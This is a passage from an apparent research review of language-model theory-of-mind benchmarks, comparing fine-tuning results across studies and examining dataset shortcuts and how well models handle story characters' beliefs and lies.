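| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 56.9% | 18.5% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 85.1% | 14.5% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 54.4% | 91.5% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| All three | 81.2% | 81.1% | 92.0% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

The model improved a lot on what it had trained on and very little on anything else. OpenToM scores stayed between 56.9% and 61.8% across all seven versions. This is good evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model did not learn a general skill from these data. It is less clear whether other models could, since Sarangi and Salam tested only this one.

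Sclar and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ExploreToM greatly improved performance on Hi-ToM, while two other studies found that it lowered performance.

| Study | Model | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 59% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% | 37.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 34.0% to 35.3% |
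| Zhong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.5% | 31.3% to 32.5% |

The Llama model started from a lower score, and Sclar and colleagues trained it on 79,700 examples, including plain lists of events and rewritten stories. Sarangi and Salam used 900 examples, all rewritten. Either difference could explain the results. Since ExploreToM appears to have no lies and no trust rule, the gain to 59% probably came from better tracking of objects and witnesses. None of the three studies reports whether Hi-ToM scores changed more on stories with or without lies.

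The losses may have come from shortcuts in ExploreToM. Zhong and colleagues found that, when a story mentions or emphasizes one room, naming that room correctly answers 98% of the questions about rooms, and that naming the last container mentioned correctly answers 72% of the questions about containers. Together, the two rules score 87%. These figures seem to leave out the yes/no questions, which are also biased. Lu and colleagues counted "yes" as the correct answer to 22% of all ExploreToM questions and "no" to only 4%, so always answering "yes" gets about 85% of the yes/no questions right. A habit of naming the last container mentioned would lower scores on Hi-ToM.

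### Training without the known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues checked eight benchmarks for shortcuts before choosing their training data. They had a language model propose simple rules, turned each rule into code, and tested it on questions the model had not seen. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the answer.

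Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM failed this audit. Zhong and colleagues trained on the other four benchmarks instead of repairing these. The four included OpenToM and ToMATO, a set of conversations with questions about beliefs, emotions and intentions. On OpenToM, reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46% to 89%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. The two methods did equally well on first-order belief questions and differed only on second-order ones.

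The held-out tests were more encouraging than those of Sarangi and Salam:

- After training only on order 1 of OpenToM, the model scored 74% at order 2 with reinforcement learning and 65% with supervised fine-tuning, up from 46%.
- After training on OpenToM, reinforcement learning raised its score on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4% and on ExploreToM from 62% to 71%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8% and raised the ExploreToM score only to 63.5%.
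- When the researchers changed a few words in OpenToM stories so that the correct answer flipped, the model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 89% to 81%. The one trained by supervised fine-tuning fell from 83% to 66%.

The two studies are compatible, since all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets failed the audit. But the largest gain on another benchmark was on ExploreToM, and that gain may not reflect better reasoning, because two simple rules can solve most of ExploreToM. The gain on ToMATO was only three points. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that an audit can also miss shortcuts nobody thought to propose.

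Dropping Hi-ToM also removed its trust rule and every question above order 2. The results suggest that models can learn to reason better about beliefs from cleaner data, but they do not show whether a model can learn why a listener believes a lie. The flipped stories are the most useful part for that question, because the same method could produce the versions of the pear story in which Aiden is asleep or there is a camera.

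### StorySim and early events

Models may also use shortcuts without any special training. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, test for this with StorySim, which generates stories about characters walking between connected rooms. The researchers fix a few key events and their timing, and the program fills in the rest at random. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both had perfect scores on a copy of the Sally-Anne test. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

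In a harder experiment, Getachew and Saparov gave models stories with 100 events and asked two kinds of question with the same answer. One asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and the other asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Most models did better on the second kind. GPT-5.4 did extremely well on it but struggled with the question about beliefs.

Getachew and Saparov take this as a sign that beliefs are harder for models than events. However, the question about events also points to the relevant part of the story, whereas a model answering the question about beliefs has to work out that the meeting matters. Some of the difference could therefore come from the difficulty of searching a long story.

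StorySim also varied how soon a character's belief became out of date, with the expectation that models might wrongly name the last place Alice went. It reports evidence that models use simple heuristics and rely too much on earlier events. On Hi-ToM, a preference for early events could raise a model's score on deep questions, because their answers in one-chapter stories often date from the first exit. StorySim's main experiments have no messages, so they do not show what models do when the latest information is a lie.

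### Conversations and lies with a purpose

Missing a conversation matters more in FANToM than in Hi-ToM. Suppose Sally leaves a table, and Anne then tells Ben that a picnic has moved to the beach. Sally's belief is out of date because she missed what Anne said, and nobody has lied. In FANToM, a model has to find the important fact in ordinary talk and work out who was there to hear it. Hi-ToM makes this easier by stating each message, and who heard it, in a separate sentence.

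FANToM also tests the same knowledge in several ways, and Sarangi and Salam's results show why this helps. Their untrained model scored 27% on questions with two answers, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been biased towards the wrong one. Reversing its choices would have scored 73%. Training raised the score to 91.5%, but the model still often failed to list who knew what. It got 41% of the lists right, compared with about 70% if it had judged each of four characters correctly 91.5% of the time.

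FANToM also has shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues found that, for questions about whether someone knows a fact, answering "yes" whenever the person's name appears in a shortened version of the conversation is right 85% of the time. FANToM's conversations are also long, at more than 1,000 tokens. Sclar and colleagues give this as the reason Llama-3.1-8B still scored close to zero on FANToM after fine-tuning on ExploreToM, where the training examples had at most 300 tokens.

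Unlike FANToM, TactfulToM requires a model to explain lies, specifically white lies in generated conversations. If Ben tells Anne that he loves her burnt cake, a model has to recognize not only that Anne believes him but also that Ben dislikes the cake and wants to spare her feelings. Hi-ToM does not test this, because its characters have no reason to lie and a program picks the places they name.

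People also fit their lies to what the hearer knows, as Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke emphasize. Suppose Isabella wants to keep the pear for herself. Charlotte last saw it in the blue suitcase, so the safest lie is that it is still there. Charlotte would have little reason to doubt this, even if she did not trust Isabella. Asking where Charlotte thinks the pear is would not test this, since the answer is "blue suitcase" with or without the lie. It would be better to ask what Isabella should say to keep Charlotte away from the pear, because a model would have to start from what Charlotte already believes.
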